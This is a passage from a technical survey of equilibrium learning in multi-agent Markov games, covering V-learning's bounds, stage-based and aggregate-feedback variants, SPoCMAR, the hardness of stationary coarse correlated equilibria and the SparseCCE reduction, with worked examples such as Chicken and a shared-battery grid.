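- Since the good state is worth about H, an advantage of ε in total reward corresponds to a difference of only ε/H in probability. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of H²/ε² trials.

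Multiplying these factors gives H³SA/ε². The departure time matters only because transition probabilities may differ from step to step. If the probabilities must be the same at every step, the method of Domingues and colleagues gives H²SA/ε².

V-learning's CCE bound is therefore within a factor of H² (100 for a ten-step game) of the best possible. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of H to the incremental updates and their learning rate, which add the same factor in single-player Q-learning. They suggest that a regret bound that accounts for the variance of the payoffs might remove the other. For a CE, the gap also includes a factor of A.

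Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap in H for general games. In their monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Chen, Chi and colleagues still describe V-learning's dependence on the horizon as suboptimal, and they conjecture that the lower bound is the true limit. With a simulator, the algorithm of Li and colleagues already matches the lower bound in H, because its H⁴ counts single transitions, which is equivalent to H³ when counted in episodes of H transitions.

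The lower bound is tight for one player. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits earlier work with an algorithm that needs about H³SA/ε² episodes, and *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) describes the remaining difference from the lower bound as logarithmic. Proving a higher lower bound for games would require an example in which the players' interaction itself makes learning harder.

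Several recent results that appear to improve the dependence on H concern something else. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) improves the dependence on the time horizon, but uses that term for the number of rounds T. Its players come within about (log T)/T of a CCE, a rate that the lower bound rules out for players who have to estimate values from sampled episodes.

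*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) has a bound of order H⁴S²A⁴/ε² for a finite table of states and actions. This bound has one less power of H than V-learning's but higher powers of S and A, and it is for robust games under a different model of how players interact with the game. The V-learning variant in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) needs H⁵SA/ε² episodes even in games where a player's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions. Both this variant and the one in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) work in stages, replacing V-learning's gradual forgetting with local restarts.

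## Variants of V-learning: local stages, aggregate signals, full feedback

The most complicated part of V-learning is its bandit learner. The weight of each visit changes as more visits follow, so the learner needs low regret under weights that can't be computed in advance. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by dividing the visits to each state-step pair into stages and restarting the pair's learner after each stage. An ordinary bandit algorithm is then enough, and the bound on the number of episodes stays the same.

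### Stages at each state-step pair

The first stage at a pair lasts H visits, and each later stage is longer than the last by a factor of 1 + 1/H, rounded down. During a stage the player's value estimate for the pair stays fixed. After the last of the stage's n visits, the player does two things:

1. It replaces the estimate with the average of r + V(s′, h+1) over those n visits plus a bonus of 6√(H²A/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and caps the result at H − h + 1.
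2. It discards the stage's data and restarts the learner, with equal probabilities for all actions.

The learner is Exp3, a standard algorithm that lowers an action's probability exponentially as its estimated total loss grows. It estimates losses with a small γ in the denominator, as V-learning's learner does. All visits in a stage count equally and the player knows the stage's length in advance, so Exp3's usual step size and regret bound apply.

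The estimates for the next step can still change in the middle of a stage, because the pairs at that step have stages of their own. In PLL, these estimates stay fixed within an epoch. The changes are harmless here because Exp3's regret bound holds even if an adversary picks the losses.

How fast the stages grow determines how errors build up over the horizon. Each payoff in a stage of n visits has weight 1/n in the new estimate, and the player uses that estimate for the whole next stage, which has at most (1 + 1/H)n visits. The payoff's total influence is therefore at most 1 + 1/H, the same as in V-learning, and an error grows by a factor of at most e over H steps. If each stage were twice as long as the one before, the same argument would give a factor of 2 per step, or 2^H over the episode. If the stages had constant length, errors would not grow, but the estimates would never become more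 accurate.

The drawback of slow growth is that each estimate uses only about 1/(H+1) of the visits so far. With H = 10, a player starting its 102nd stage at a pair has visited it about 939,000 times, but its estimate uses only the latest 85,338 visits. After N total visits, the bonus is of order √(H³A/N), as in V-learning.

In the two-step game, suppose again that the players visit the starting pair 100,000 times while they value Chicken at 7, and that their estimate then falls to 5. With H = 2, each stage is half as long as all earlier stages combined. The payoffs based on the old estimate drop out by about visit 225,000 at the latest. Under V-learning, they would still have about 9% of the weight at that point.

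### Counting the restarts

For large N, a pair goes through about H log(N/H²) stages in N visits. With H = 10, the first million visits complete 101 stages, and the next million add only about seven.

In a game with ten states and ten steps, ten million episodes that visit the states evenly would therefore cause about 10,000 restarts, 101 at each of the 100 state-step pairs, compared with up to 11 billion epochs under PLL. When a stage ends for a pair at step 10, only that pair's learner restarts, whereas a lock in PLL resets every pair at the earlier steps. The pairs at step 9 keep their data and use the new estimate starting with their next visit.

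They can keep their data because the output is again a replay of past episodes. On reaching a state with index k, the players draw one visit uniformly at random from the pair's last completed stage before episode k and play the policies from that visit's episode. The printed pseudocode has them act before drawing the visit, but the proof requires the draw to come first. With H = 10 and steady visits, each draw reduces the index to 10/11 of its value on average, so after ten draws it averages about 39% of its starting value, compared with 42% in V-learning.

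Learning an ε-CCE takes about H⁵SA/ε² episodes. (The paper's introduction has A² instead of A, but the theorem and its proof have A.) To learn an ε-CE, the players replace Exp3 with Blum and Mansour's construction, which takes about H⁵SA²/ε² episodes. Both bounds match those of Jin and colleagues. The constants are large, but somewhat smaller than in V-learning. With H = 10, two actions and a logarithmic factor of 25, an estimate at step 10 stays at its maximum for about the first two million visits, compared with five million in V-learning.

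The paper also reports simulations on two small cooperative tasks, GoodState and BoxPushing, averaged over 20 runs. The policies that the players used during learning stabilized and earned high rewards, although the theorem covers only the replay. They earned more than independent Q-learners, and in some cases nearly as much as a central controller. But high rewards are weak evidence of equilibrium, as the example of drivers in Chicken who always give way showed.

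### Adjusting the stages to an aggregate signal

In many games, the other players affect a player's reward only through a total, such as the demand that sets the price of electricity. In an aggregative Markov game, a player's reward depends on the state, its own action and a summary of the others' actions, but the transitions may depend on the joint action in any way.

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, from March 2026, uses this signal to set stage lengths. After a stage of L visits, the next one has λ(1 + 1/H)L visits, rounded down. λ is at most 1 and rises with the spread of the signal during the stage, so the steadier the total has been, the less data the player collects before updating its estimate. The learner is Tsallis-INF, whose regret bound lacks a logarithmic factor that Exp3's has.

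The bound for an ε-CCE is H⁵SA/ε² episodes, so in the worst case the signal brings no improvement over fixed stages. The signal affects when the player updates its estimates, but it contains no information about actions the player didn't take.

The rule as printed can also stop the stages from growing. The first stage has H visits, so the second has λ(H + 1), rounded down, which is H for every λ below 1. As long as λ stays below 1, every stage has H visits, and the bonus is 4√(HA) times the square root of a logarithmic factor. With two actions and a logarithmic factor of 25, this is more than any player can earn unless the game has over 800 steps, so no estimate would ever leave its maximum. The proof ignores the rounding and assumes that stage lengths grow geometrically. It also needs a regret bound that holds with high probability, but the standard bound for Tsallis-INF is on expected regret.

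The simulation is a two-step game between two fishermen. Each fisherman uses many nets or few, and the fish stock is high or low. If both use few nets, the stock is always high at the next step. If both use many, a high stock stays high with probability 1/5 and a low stock stays low. Each player's total reward settled at about 19.2 to 19.5, more than independent Q-learners earned. The paper doesn't measure how much a player could gain by deviating or compare adaptive stages with fixed ones, so the experiment gives little evidence about the value of the signal.

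### Scoring the actions a player did not take

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, Mu, Chen and Jia get more information from the same signal. They assume that each player knows its own reward function and can work out the others' total, perhaps from a price. After visiting a state, the player can then calculate the immediate reward that each of its actions would have earned. It still can't tell where another action would have led, so it learns about the next state's value only for the action it took.

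With j steps left, including the current one, the learner adds the following to the estimated loss of each action a:

(1 − r(a)) / j + 1[a was taken] · (j − 1 − V(s′, h+1)) / (j(p(a) + β)).

Here r(a) is the immediate reward that a would have earned, p(a) is the player's probability of choosing it, and β is a small constant that plays the role of γ. The first part is exact for every action, while the second is the usual bandit estimate. The learner also adds a forecast of each action's next immediate loss, which is the average for that action so far in the stage. The learner's regret bound is lower when these forecasts are accurate.

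The improvement is greatest at the last step, where only immediate rewards matter. The player has complete feedback there, and its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of actions instead of in proportion to √A. With ten steps left, the immediate reward makes up a tenth of the possible total, and the player learns about the other nine tenths as before. Mu and colleagues prove that the new error bound for a long stage of n visits is lower than the one for plain Exp3 by at least

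(2√A − 3/√2)√(ι/n),

where ι is a logarithmic factor. The bound for plain Exp3 is of order j√(Aι/n), so this guaranteed saving is a fraction of order 1/j. The number of episodes for an ε-CCE remains of order H⁵SA/ε².

The factor A would disappear if, at every pair, the players could also predict the value of the next state to within about 1/√A of its range. Mu and colleagues analyse a variant of the algorithm for this case. The condition is strong because an aggregate that determines a player's reward may contain little information about the next state.

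The follow-up also fixes the stage rule. Each stage is now at least one visit longer than the last, and λ is large enough that, apart from rounding, stages grow by a factor of at least 1 + 1/(2H). A version of Exp3 with a high-probability bound replaces Tsallis-INF. To learn a CE, the players combine copies of this learner by Ito's method, which takes about H⁵SA²/ε² episodes, again the same number as without the signal.

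### Ten households and a shared battery

Mu and colleagues test the CCE algorithm on a simulated electricity grid with ten households and five periods. In each period, a household chooses to use 2, 3 or 4 kWh and buys or sells the difference between that and its own solar panels' output. The state consists of the grid's renewable output and the charge of a shared 12 kWh battery. The price rises with total demand and falls when renewable output or the battery's charge is high, so a household can work out total demand from the price.

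Each algorithm trained for 20,000 episodes with five random seeds. The gap below is the most any household could gain by deviating from the players' current policies. The paper reports gaps on a normalised scale, and the table converts them to yuan.

| Algorithm | Final gap | Average gap in training | Reward per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | 3.32 | 3.43 | 12.87 |
| Stage-based V-learning | 3.64 | 3.65 | 12.85 |
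| Stage-based V-learning with adaptive stages | 3.58 | 3.68 | 12.87 |
| Mu and colleagues, bandit feedback only | 3.72 | 3.77 | 12.77 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 8.12 | not reported | 14.63 |

Scoring all actions reduced the final gap by about 11% compared with the same algorithm under bandit feedback. Adapting the stages had no clear effect, slightly lowering the final gap but slightly raising the average gap. The deep Q-learners earned the highest rewards but had by far the largest gap in the table, so high rewards again did not mean that play was close to equilibrium.

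All these gaps are for the current policies, which the theorem does not cover. It does cover the replay, whose gap was 1.38 yuan, much smaller but still about a tenth of what a household earns in an episode. The paper reports no such figure for the other algorithms.

The gaps also changed little during training (first two columns), possibly because of the size of the bonus. With the theorem's bonus and a 5% chance of failure, the estimate for a state at the last step would stay at its maximum until that state had been visited roughly 5,000 times, and the last step has up to 39 states. If the simulation used this bonus, the households would have compared little more than immediate rewards for most of the run. The new algorithm helps with exactly that comparison, so its advantage might be smaller in a longer run where future values mattered.

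### When players see every action's expected payoff

The players can approach equilibrium much faster if they see the expected payoff of every action, including its effect on the next state. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (November 2025) assumes an oracle that provides this information. In every iteration and at every state-step pair, each player receives the average reward and the next-state probabilities for each of its actions, given the others' current policies.

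Against an adversary, average regret falls no faster than 1/√T over T iterations. When all the players use the same smooth algorithm, however, their policies change slowly, and the latest payoffs are a good forecast of the next ones. An optimistic learner uses this by counting the latest payoffs a second time. Leaving out constants and factors of H, its total regret at a pair is at most

(log T)/η + η · (movement of the others) − (1/η) · (own movement),

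where η is the learning rate and a player's movement is the sum of the squared changes in its policy. When one adds this up over all players, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones if η is small enough.

The sum of the players' regrets doesn't limit any one player's regret if some regrets are very negative. The algorithm therefore lowers a player's learning rate whenever every fixed action would have earned much less than the player did. The proof can then use a modified regret that is never negative. The sum of these modified regrets is also never negative, which limits the players' total movement. This limits each player's regret to order log T.

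The value updates and the replay use V-learning's weights. After T iterations, the most a player can gain by deviating from the replay is at most of order

H^3.5 · m · (log A)² · (log T) / T.

The learning rate is 1/(24H^1.5·m), which contributes a factor of H^1.5·m to the bound, where m is the number of players. The range of the payoffs contributes another factor of H, and adding up the regret over H steps contributes the last. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound because every iteration updates all of them.

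The best earlier rate for a CCE was (log T)⁵/T, which Weichao Mao and others published in 2024. It applied only after on the order of 10⁸·AH⁴ iterations. The same paper gave a rate of (log T)/T for a CE, but with a factor of A^2.5 where the new CCE bound has (log A)².

The new bound also has large constants. For the toy game with two players, two actions and four steps, it takes about 36 million iterations to fall below 4, the most a player can earn in an episode. From there, halving the bound takes slightly more than twice as many iterations, whereas a 1/√T rate would require four times as many.

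These iterations are not comparable with V-learning's episodes. Each iteration requires exact averages at every pair, which the players can calculate only if they know the game and one another's policies. In an unknown game they would have to estimate the averages by playing, and the lower bound of order H³SA/ε² episodes rules out such a fast rate. The paper leaves unknown games to future work.

Its experiment consists of nine random games with two players, two states, two actions and two steps. The gap shrank at about the predicted rate. But in these games the players' actions at step 1 don't affect step 2, because the state stays the same with probability 0.8 whatever they do. Each game therefore amounts to a few separate one-shot games, without the interaction between steps that makes stochastic games hard. The experiment doesn't include the earlier algorithm for comparison.

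Removing the last factor of log T would require total regret to stay below a constant however long play continues. Yang and Ma achieved a rate of 1/T for two-player zero-sum stochastic games in 2023. For general stochastic games, the November 2025 paper lists constant regret as an open problem, and nobody seems to have extended the 2026 constant-regret results for one-shot games to this setting.

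## Equilibria in Markov and stationary policies

An equilibrium in Markov policies is simpler than V-learning's replay of past episodes. It is a table with one distribution over joint actions for each of the SH state-step pairs, so a mediator only has to look up the current pair. It is also easier to check, because backward induction finds the most a player could gain by deviating from a fixed table. With a replay, the best deviation may depend on everything the player has seen.

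PLL outputs such a table, but its bound grows exponentially with H. For two-player zero-sum games, Golowich describes a version of V-learning that outputs Markov policies and whose value estimates never increase. In general games, pre-2022 algorithms for learning Markov equilibria needed a number of episodes that grew exponentially with the number of players.

### A growing set of reachable pairs

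Daskalakis and colleagues avoid both exponentials with SPoCMAR (Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax). Like BILL, it learns backwards from the last step, but it gets to each state using policies that the players have stored instead of the simulator that BILL needs.

The players keep a set of known pairs, which is empty at first. For each known pair they store a cover policy, which is a joint policy that has reached the pair reasonably often. Each stage then goes as follows:

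1. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, start a new bandit learner at every state. Take each cover policy for step h in turn, and also the policy of acting uniformly at random, and play K episodes with each. Follow that policy up to step h − 1 and let the learners act at step h. Later actions don't matter.
2. At a known pair, give the learner the payoff r + V̂ᵢ(s′, h+1). At an unknown pair, give it the maximum, H − h + 1, whatever the player did.
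3. Before moving back a step, set the estimate for each known pair to its average payoff and the estimate for each unknown pair to the maximum. Keep a record of the joint actions at every state.
4. After step 1, combine the records into a Markov policy that draws a joint action from the current pair's record. Play some test episodes with this policy and count how often it reaches each pair.
5. If it reaches any unknown pairs in at least a share p = ε/(16SH²) of the test episodes, mark them as known, store the policy as their cover policy and begin a new stage. Otherwise stop and output the policy.

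In the two-step game with Chicken, the learners at step 1 get the maximum payoff for both actions in stage 1, so they keep choosing each action half the time. The players reach Chicken in about a quarter of the test episodes, and all three pairs become known. In stage 2 they use the stored policy to visit Chicken and learn how to play it, and only then decide whether to enter. They find no new pairs and stop. If the first player's estimate for Chicken falls to 3.9 during stage 2, the players still collect data on Chicken, because the stored policy takes them there regardless.

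### Why there are few stages

A known pair stays known, and every stage except the last adds at least one. The first stage adds at least one pair at every step, since some state must receive at least 1/S of the visits at that step. The number of stages is therefore at most (S − 1)H + 2. With ten states and ten steps, this bound is 92 stages, while PLL's locking rules allow about 11 billion epochs.

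A lock in PLL records a value, which becomes invalid when the players change how they play at later steps. A known pair in SPoCMAR records that a stored policy reaches it with a certain probability. That probability stays valid because it depends only on the policy and the game's transitions, which don't change.

SPoCMAR discards more than PLL, because it relearns every step, including the last, in each stage. But the players can return to all the known pairs at once, so one stage is enough to redo the whole backward induction. In PLL, a reset sets a pair's estimate back to the maximum, which can make the players explore the same states again.

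In the earlier example with ten corridors and eleven steps, a player who always takes the action that looks best needs 184,757 epochs under PLL's rules but 11 stages under SPoCMAR. Under SPoCMAR, the player's first visit to a corridor makes all of that corridor's pairs known. In the next stage, the player learns that the corridor is worth nothing and then tries another.

### How many episodes SPoCMAR needs

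By Theorem 4.2 of Daskalakis and colleagues, SPoCMAR finds an ε-CCE in Markov policies in about

H¹⁰S³A/ε³

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where ε bounds the gain over the whole episode. The computation is polynomial too. The exponents build up as follows:

- Accurate value estimates take on the order of H⁶/ε² visits to each known pair, and low regret takes H⁴A/ε². The proof asks for H⁶A/ε², which covers both.
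- A cover policy may reach its pair with a probability of only p/2. Dividing the visits by this probability gives a K of order SH⁸A/ε³.
- A stage uses up to S cover policies at each of H steps, and there are about SH stages. This multiplies K by S²H².

The proof has a small error in its count of test episodes. The players estimate the whole distribution over states at each step to within p/2, which takes on the order of S/p² episodes per stage, but the final sum omits the square. With more than about H⁵A/ε states, the number of test episodes would exceed the stated bound. However, the players only need to distinguish pairs that the policy reaches with probability at least 2p from those it reaches with probability below p/2. By a Chernoff bound, about 1/p test episodes are enough for that, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem then holds for any number of states.

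The table compares the bounds, where ε is the average gain per step. The last column is for ten states, ten steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Output | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLL | CE, Markov | S⁶A³H¹³(S+1)^H/ε⁶ | 9 × 10³⁵ (sharper epoch count) |
| SPoCMAR | CCE, Markov | H⁷S³A/ε³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| V-learning | CCE, history-dependent | H³SA/ε² | 2 × 10⁶ |

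SPoCMAR's bound is therefore larger than V-learning's by a factor of H⁴S²/ε. V-learning keeps using its data as its estimates change, while SPoCMAR starts over in every stage and uses most of its episodes trying to reach pairs that its cover policies may seldom visit.

SPoCMAR's theorem covers only a CCE. But the proof uses the learners' regret only once, to compare the recorded actions with the best fixed action. If the learners instead had low swap regret with high probability, the same argument should give a CE. Recommendations would be independent across pairs, as in PLL's output, so a player would gain nothing from remembering earlier ones.

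### Shared randomness during learning

V-learning's players need a common random seed only for the final replay, but SPoCMAR's players also need one while they learn, because a cover policy may depend on correlation between their actions. Suppose ten players reach a state only if they all enter, and that everyone entered in half of the recorded episodes and no one did in the other half. The players reach the state half the time if they all draw the same recorded episode, but only once in 1,024 episodes on average if each draws one independently.

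No further communication is necessary. Each player stores its own past actions, and the shared bits tell everyone which entry of the record to use. All players see the same states, so they also agree on which pairs are known. An episode requires at most H draws, so the total number of bits is of order H¹¹S³A/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. (The paper prints H⁷, which doesn't follow from its own value of K.)

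### Games without a last step

A discounted game has no last step, and a reward at step h is weighted by γ^(h−1), where the discount factor γ is below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the horizon. Rewards after the first log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps contribute at most a fraction ε of this maximum. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 steps.

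Players can therefore stop after that many steps and use a finite-horizon algorithm. For SPoCMAR, Daskalakis and colleagues give a bound of order S³A/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε³) episodes. (They measure gains as a share of the largest possible total, and on that scale an exponent of 7 instead of 10 is enough.)

The result is a separate table for every step. But in a game without a last step, rewards and transitions usually don't depend on the step, so a stationary policy, which uses one table for all steps, is more natural. Every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, which is also a stationary CCE.

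With one player, linear programming finds the best stationary policy in time polynomial in log(1/(1 − γ)), so the running time stays polynomial even when the effective horizon is exponentially long. For turn-based two-player zero-sum games, value iteration takes time polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). In 2023, Golowich listed as a major open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for these games when γ = 1 − 2^(−S). The best algorithm known at the time took 2^O(√S) time.

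### Why a stationary CCE is hard to find

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding a stationary CCE in general games is PPAD-hard, even with two players, two actions each and a discount factor of 1/2. Their conditions on the permitted gain are much the same as those in Farina and colleagues' later theorem for single-controller games. If the equilibrium only has to hold from the start of the game, the unconditional result requires a permitted gain of order 1/S. The 1/S arises because the game starts in a random state, so an average gain of at most ε/S guarantees a gain of at most ε in every state.

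In one-shot games a CCE is easy to find because the players may correlate their actions. The hardness proof for stationary CCEs uses turn-based games, where each state has one controller, the only player whose action matters there, so there is nothing to correlate. If each controller independently plays its own part of a stationary CCE, the distribution of play stays the same, so the result is a stationary Nash equilibrium. In these games, finding a stationary CCE is therefore as hard as finding a stationary Nash equilibrium. It is no harder in general, since every Nash equilibrium is a CCE. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that approximating a stationary Nash equilibrium that holds from every state is PPAD-complete, as is approximating a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game.

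As in the single-controller proof, the hardness comes from circuits with loops, and the game has a state for every node. Here a node's value is the probability that the state's controller plays 1, so it can be any number between 0 and 1. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard even if each gate may be off by a small constant.

Golowich works through a gate that sets v to the sum of u₁ and u₂, capped at 1. It needs a helper state w:

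- In w, playing 0 leads to u₁ or u₂ with equal probability, and playing 1 leads to v. The controller of w earns 1 if the next controller plays 1 in u₁ or u₂, and 1/2 if it plays 1 in v.
- In v, playing 0 leads to w, and playing 1 ends the game. The controller of v earns 1/2 if the controller of w then plays 1, and loses 1/2 if it plays 0.

Let u₁ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.3, and let the discount factor γ be so small that only the next reward matters. For the controller of w, playing 0 is worth 0.25γ and playing 1 is worth γv/2. The only stable value of v is 0.5, where these are equal. If v were 0.7, the controller of w would play 1, so the controller of v would always play 0 to go to w, and v would be 0. If v were 0.4, the controller of w would play 0, so the controller of v would always play 1 to avoid w, and v would be 1.

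The small discount factor γ is not a restriction, because a game with a discount factor of 1/2 that ends with probability 1 − 2γ after every step has an effective discount factor of γ.

To use only two players, Daskalakis and colleagues have one player control all the nodes and the other control all the helper states. Two gates may then require different rewards for the same player in the same state. They solve this by giving each gate its own copies of its input nodes, since a copy can have different rewards from the original. Each copy compares the original's value with evenly spaced thresholds and averages the results.

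### How backward induction avoids the problem

Backward induction doesn't have to find a value of v that is consistent with itself. At each step, a controller only has to respond to what the others will do at the next step, which the algorithm has already fixed. Suppose the game above has a last step, and the controllers of u₁ and u₂ always play 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The choices in v and w make no difference at the last step, so let both controllers play 0 there. Working backwards gives:

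| Steps left after this one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action in w | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern repeats every four steps without settling. The controller of v plays 1 half the time on average, but never with probability 0.5 at any step. This is an equilibrium, and finding it required no search. A stationary policy would have to satisfy the same conditions with a single probability for v, and in a large circuit it would have to do so for every node at once.

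### Cooperation that needs an endless future

Cutting off a discounted game gives an approximate equilibrium of the original, but it can exclude the equilibria that the players would prefer. Gan and Majumdar illustrate this with a game that continues only while both players cooperate. Suppose that each gets 1 if both cooperate and 1/2 if both defect, and that a player who defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. With γ = 2/3, cooperating forever is worth

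1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3,

and defecting is worth only 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If there is a last step, both players defect there. At the step before, cooperating is then worth at most 1 + (2/3)(1/2) = 4/3, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. They get 1/2 each instead of 3, however many steps the game has.

This unravelling depends on requiring an exact equilibrium. In a game of 20 steps, a player who plans from the start to defect at the last step gains only (2/3)¹⁹, or about 0.0005. Cooperation is therefore an ε-CE for any ε above that amount, if ε bounds the gain measured from the start. Backward induction still does not find it, because it requires players to respond well at every step, including those whose payoffs add almost nothing to the value measured from the start.

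Gan and Majumdar's value-set iteration searches for the correlated equilibrium of a discounted game that a coordinator most prefers. For each state, it keeps a set of vectors, with one value per player, that an equilibrium might achieve. Each round keeps only the vectors that players can obtain from some joint distribution over current actions and continuation values in the current sets, with no player gaining by disobeying. The sets converge to exactly the vectors that equilibria can achieve.

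The sets have to start large. In the cooperation game, a player can get at most 2 per step, so an initial upper limit of 6 is safe. The rounds then lower this limit to 5, 4.33, 3.89 and so on towards 3, the value of cooperation. If the estimate starts at 0 instead, as it does in a game with a last step, it goes to 1/2 and stays there.

The best equilibrium usually depends on history, for example because players punish earlier deviations. The algorithm only needs to store the value vector currently promised to the players and compute the next distribution from it, rather than store a response to every possible history.

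The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in

(1/(εδ(1 − γ)))^(m+1),

where the result is within ε of the best exact equilibrium and a player may gain up to δ by disobeying. For a fixed number of players this is polynomial in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), but the exponent grows with m. In the cooperation game with ε = δ = 0.1, the expression is 2.7 × 10⁷. With ten players it would be about 2 × 10²⁷. For turn-based games, and games in which only a constant number of players act at once, a variant takes time polynomial in m. Both tolerances are necessary. An exact optimum may require irrational probabilities, and with δ = 0 it is NP-hard even to get within a constant factor of the optimum.

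### Discounted games without shared randomness

V-learning and SPoCMAR both rely on shared random bits. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, from September 2026, studies players who share no random bits and never see one another's policies, rewards or value estimates. Its finite-horizon algorithm, in which players learn more slowly at earlier steps, needs about (C/ε)^(H+1/3) episodes. In a discounted game, the players end each episode after about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, so the exponent grows with log(1/ε).

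For a fixed discount factor, this makes the number of episodes quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, so it grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. With γ = 1/2 and ignoring C, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 5 steps and about 2 × 10⁵ episodes, while 0.01 takes 10 steps and about 5 × 10²⁰. The exponent is also proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the number of episodes is still exponential in the effective horizon. These figures assume that players see the exact value of each of their actions. A second version uses only a player's own path and costs, but it needs an assumption about how easily the players can reach each state.

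If ε and γ are constants, so is H, and the number of episodes is polynomial in the number of players. Independent learners can then efficiently approximate a CCE with policies that change from step to step. However, finding a stationary CCE that holds from every state is PPAD-hard at a small constant accuracy.

The same paper shows that polynomial-time algorithms cannot reach high accuracy. Without shared randomness, the players follow a product policy in each episode, so a polynomial-time algorithm can only produce a mixture of polynomially many product policies. For every fixed rational discount factor and every polynomial limit on the mixture's size, there is an inverse-polynomial accuracy at which no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a CCE. Foster and colleagues had proved a related hardness result for finite horizons, which the next section covers.

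The theorem for discounted games assumes "ETH for PPAD", the hypothesis that the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. The problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard in the ordinary sense, because the quasi-polynomial algorithm would then solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time.

SPoCMAR is polynomial because its output is not a small mixture of this kind. With 100 recorded joint actions at each of the toy game's 12 pairs, its table mixes up to 100¹² = 10²⁴ joint policies. The players don't have to list these policies, because they can use the shared bits to draw one joint action at a time.

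## Why the players' own play cannot have low regret

V-learning and SPoCMAR output an approximate equilibrium after a number of episodes polynomial in H, but neither guarantees that the players do well while they learn. PLL doesn't either, as the first player's wasted epoch in the Chicken game showed. In a one-shot game, by contrast, if all players keep their regret low while they learn, their history of play is itself the equilibrium.

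An algorithm with this property for stochastic games would give the players good rewards during learning and remove their need for a common random seed to carry out the equilibrium afterwards. The hardness theorems about arbitrary opponents do not rule it out, since all the players could agree to run it. Foster and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm has this property in general games if regret is measured against deviations that use memory.

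### Mixing a few product policies

Players who learn independently share no random bits, so K episodes produce a list of K product policies. If every player's regret is at most εK, the uniform mixture of those policies is an ε-CCE.

SparseCCE is the problem of computing such a list, K product policies whose uniform mixture is an ε-CCE, from a complete description of the game. "Sparse" means that K is small, typically polynomial in the size of the game. This looks much easier than learning, because the game is known and a central computer may choose all the players' policies together. If SparseCCE is hard, independent learning with low regret is at least as hard.

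A list with K = 1 always exists because a stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies, but finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In a one-shot game, the players can easily find a longer list by running exponential weights. Finding a longer list is harder in a game with several steps, because the early moves reveal which policy the players drew.

Suppose two drivers play Chicken H times in one episode and see each other's moves. A mixture picks one of three policies with equal probability. Both drivers always give way, only the first always dares, or only the second always dares. For H = 1, this is the correlated equilibrium from the first section, worth 5 to each driver. For larger H, the first driver can give way in round 1, which earns 14/3 on average, and see what the second does. If the second dared, the first keeps giving way and earns 2 per round. If the second gave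 way, which happens two times in three, the first dares from then on and earns 7 per round. The first driver therefore averages 16/3 per round after round 1, and gains (H − 2)/3 in total over following the mixture.

A mediator could prevent this by drawing a new outcome in every round, but the result would be a mixture of 3^H product policies, or 59,049 for ten rounds. The mediator could also restrict the list to policies that are Nash equilibria in every round, such as the two in which exactly one driver dares. These are easy to find in Chicken but not in general. Foster and colleagues show that a short list cannot avoid Nash equilibria altogether.

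### From a short list to a Nash equilibrium

The reduction turns any two-player one-shot game G, with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, into a stochastic game with a horizon H of n steps, or n − 1 if n is odd. At every odd step, the players play G with its payoffs scaled by 1/H. The state at the next step records their joint action, so both players see it, and nothing else happens at the even steps. The stochastic game has n² + 1 states.

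Suppose that K product Markov policies form an ε-CCE of this game. At each odd step, each policy gives a pair of independent distributions over the actions of G. If K is at most exp(ε²H), at least one of these KH/2 pairs is an 8ε-Nash equilibrium of G and can be found by checking them all.

To see why, suppose that none of them is. A deviating player knows the list of K policies, but not which one the players drew for this episode. It first gives them equal weight. After each odd step, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to the opponent's action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It forecasts the opponent's next action with the weighted average of the policies' distributions and plays a best reply to that forecast. The forecasting method is Vovk's aggregating algorithm, an online-learning method for predicting nearly as well as the best of K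 experts, which here coincides with Bayes' rule.

The forecasts are good because the opponent's policy is one of only K. The product of the probabilities they assign to the opponent's actions over the whole episode equals the average probability of that action sequence under the K policies. This average is at least 1/K times the sequence's probability under the policy actually drawn, so the logarithm of the ratio of the drawn policy's probability to the average is at most log K, however long the episode is. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance between two distributions in terms of their expected log-ratio. Together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it implies that the forecast errors at the H/2 odd steps add up to at most ½√(H log K) on average.

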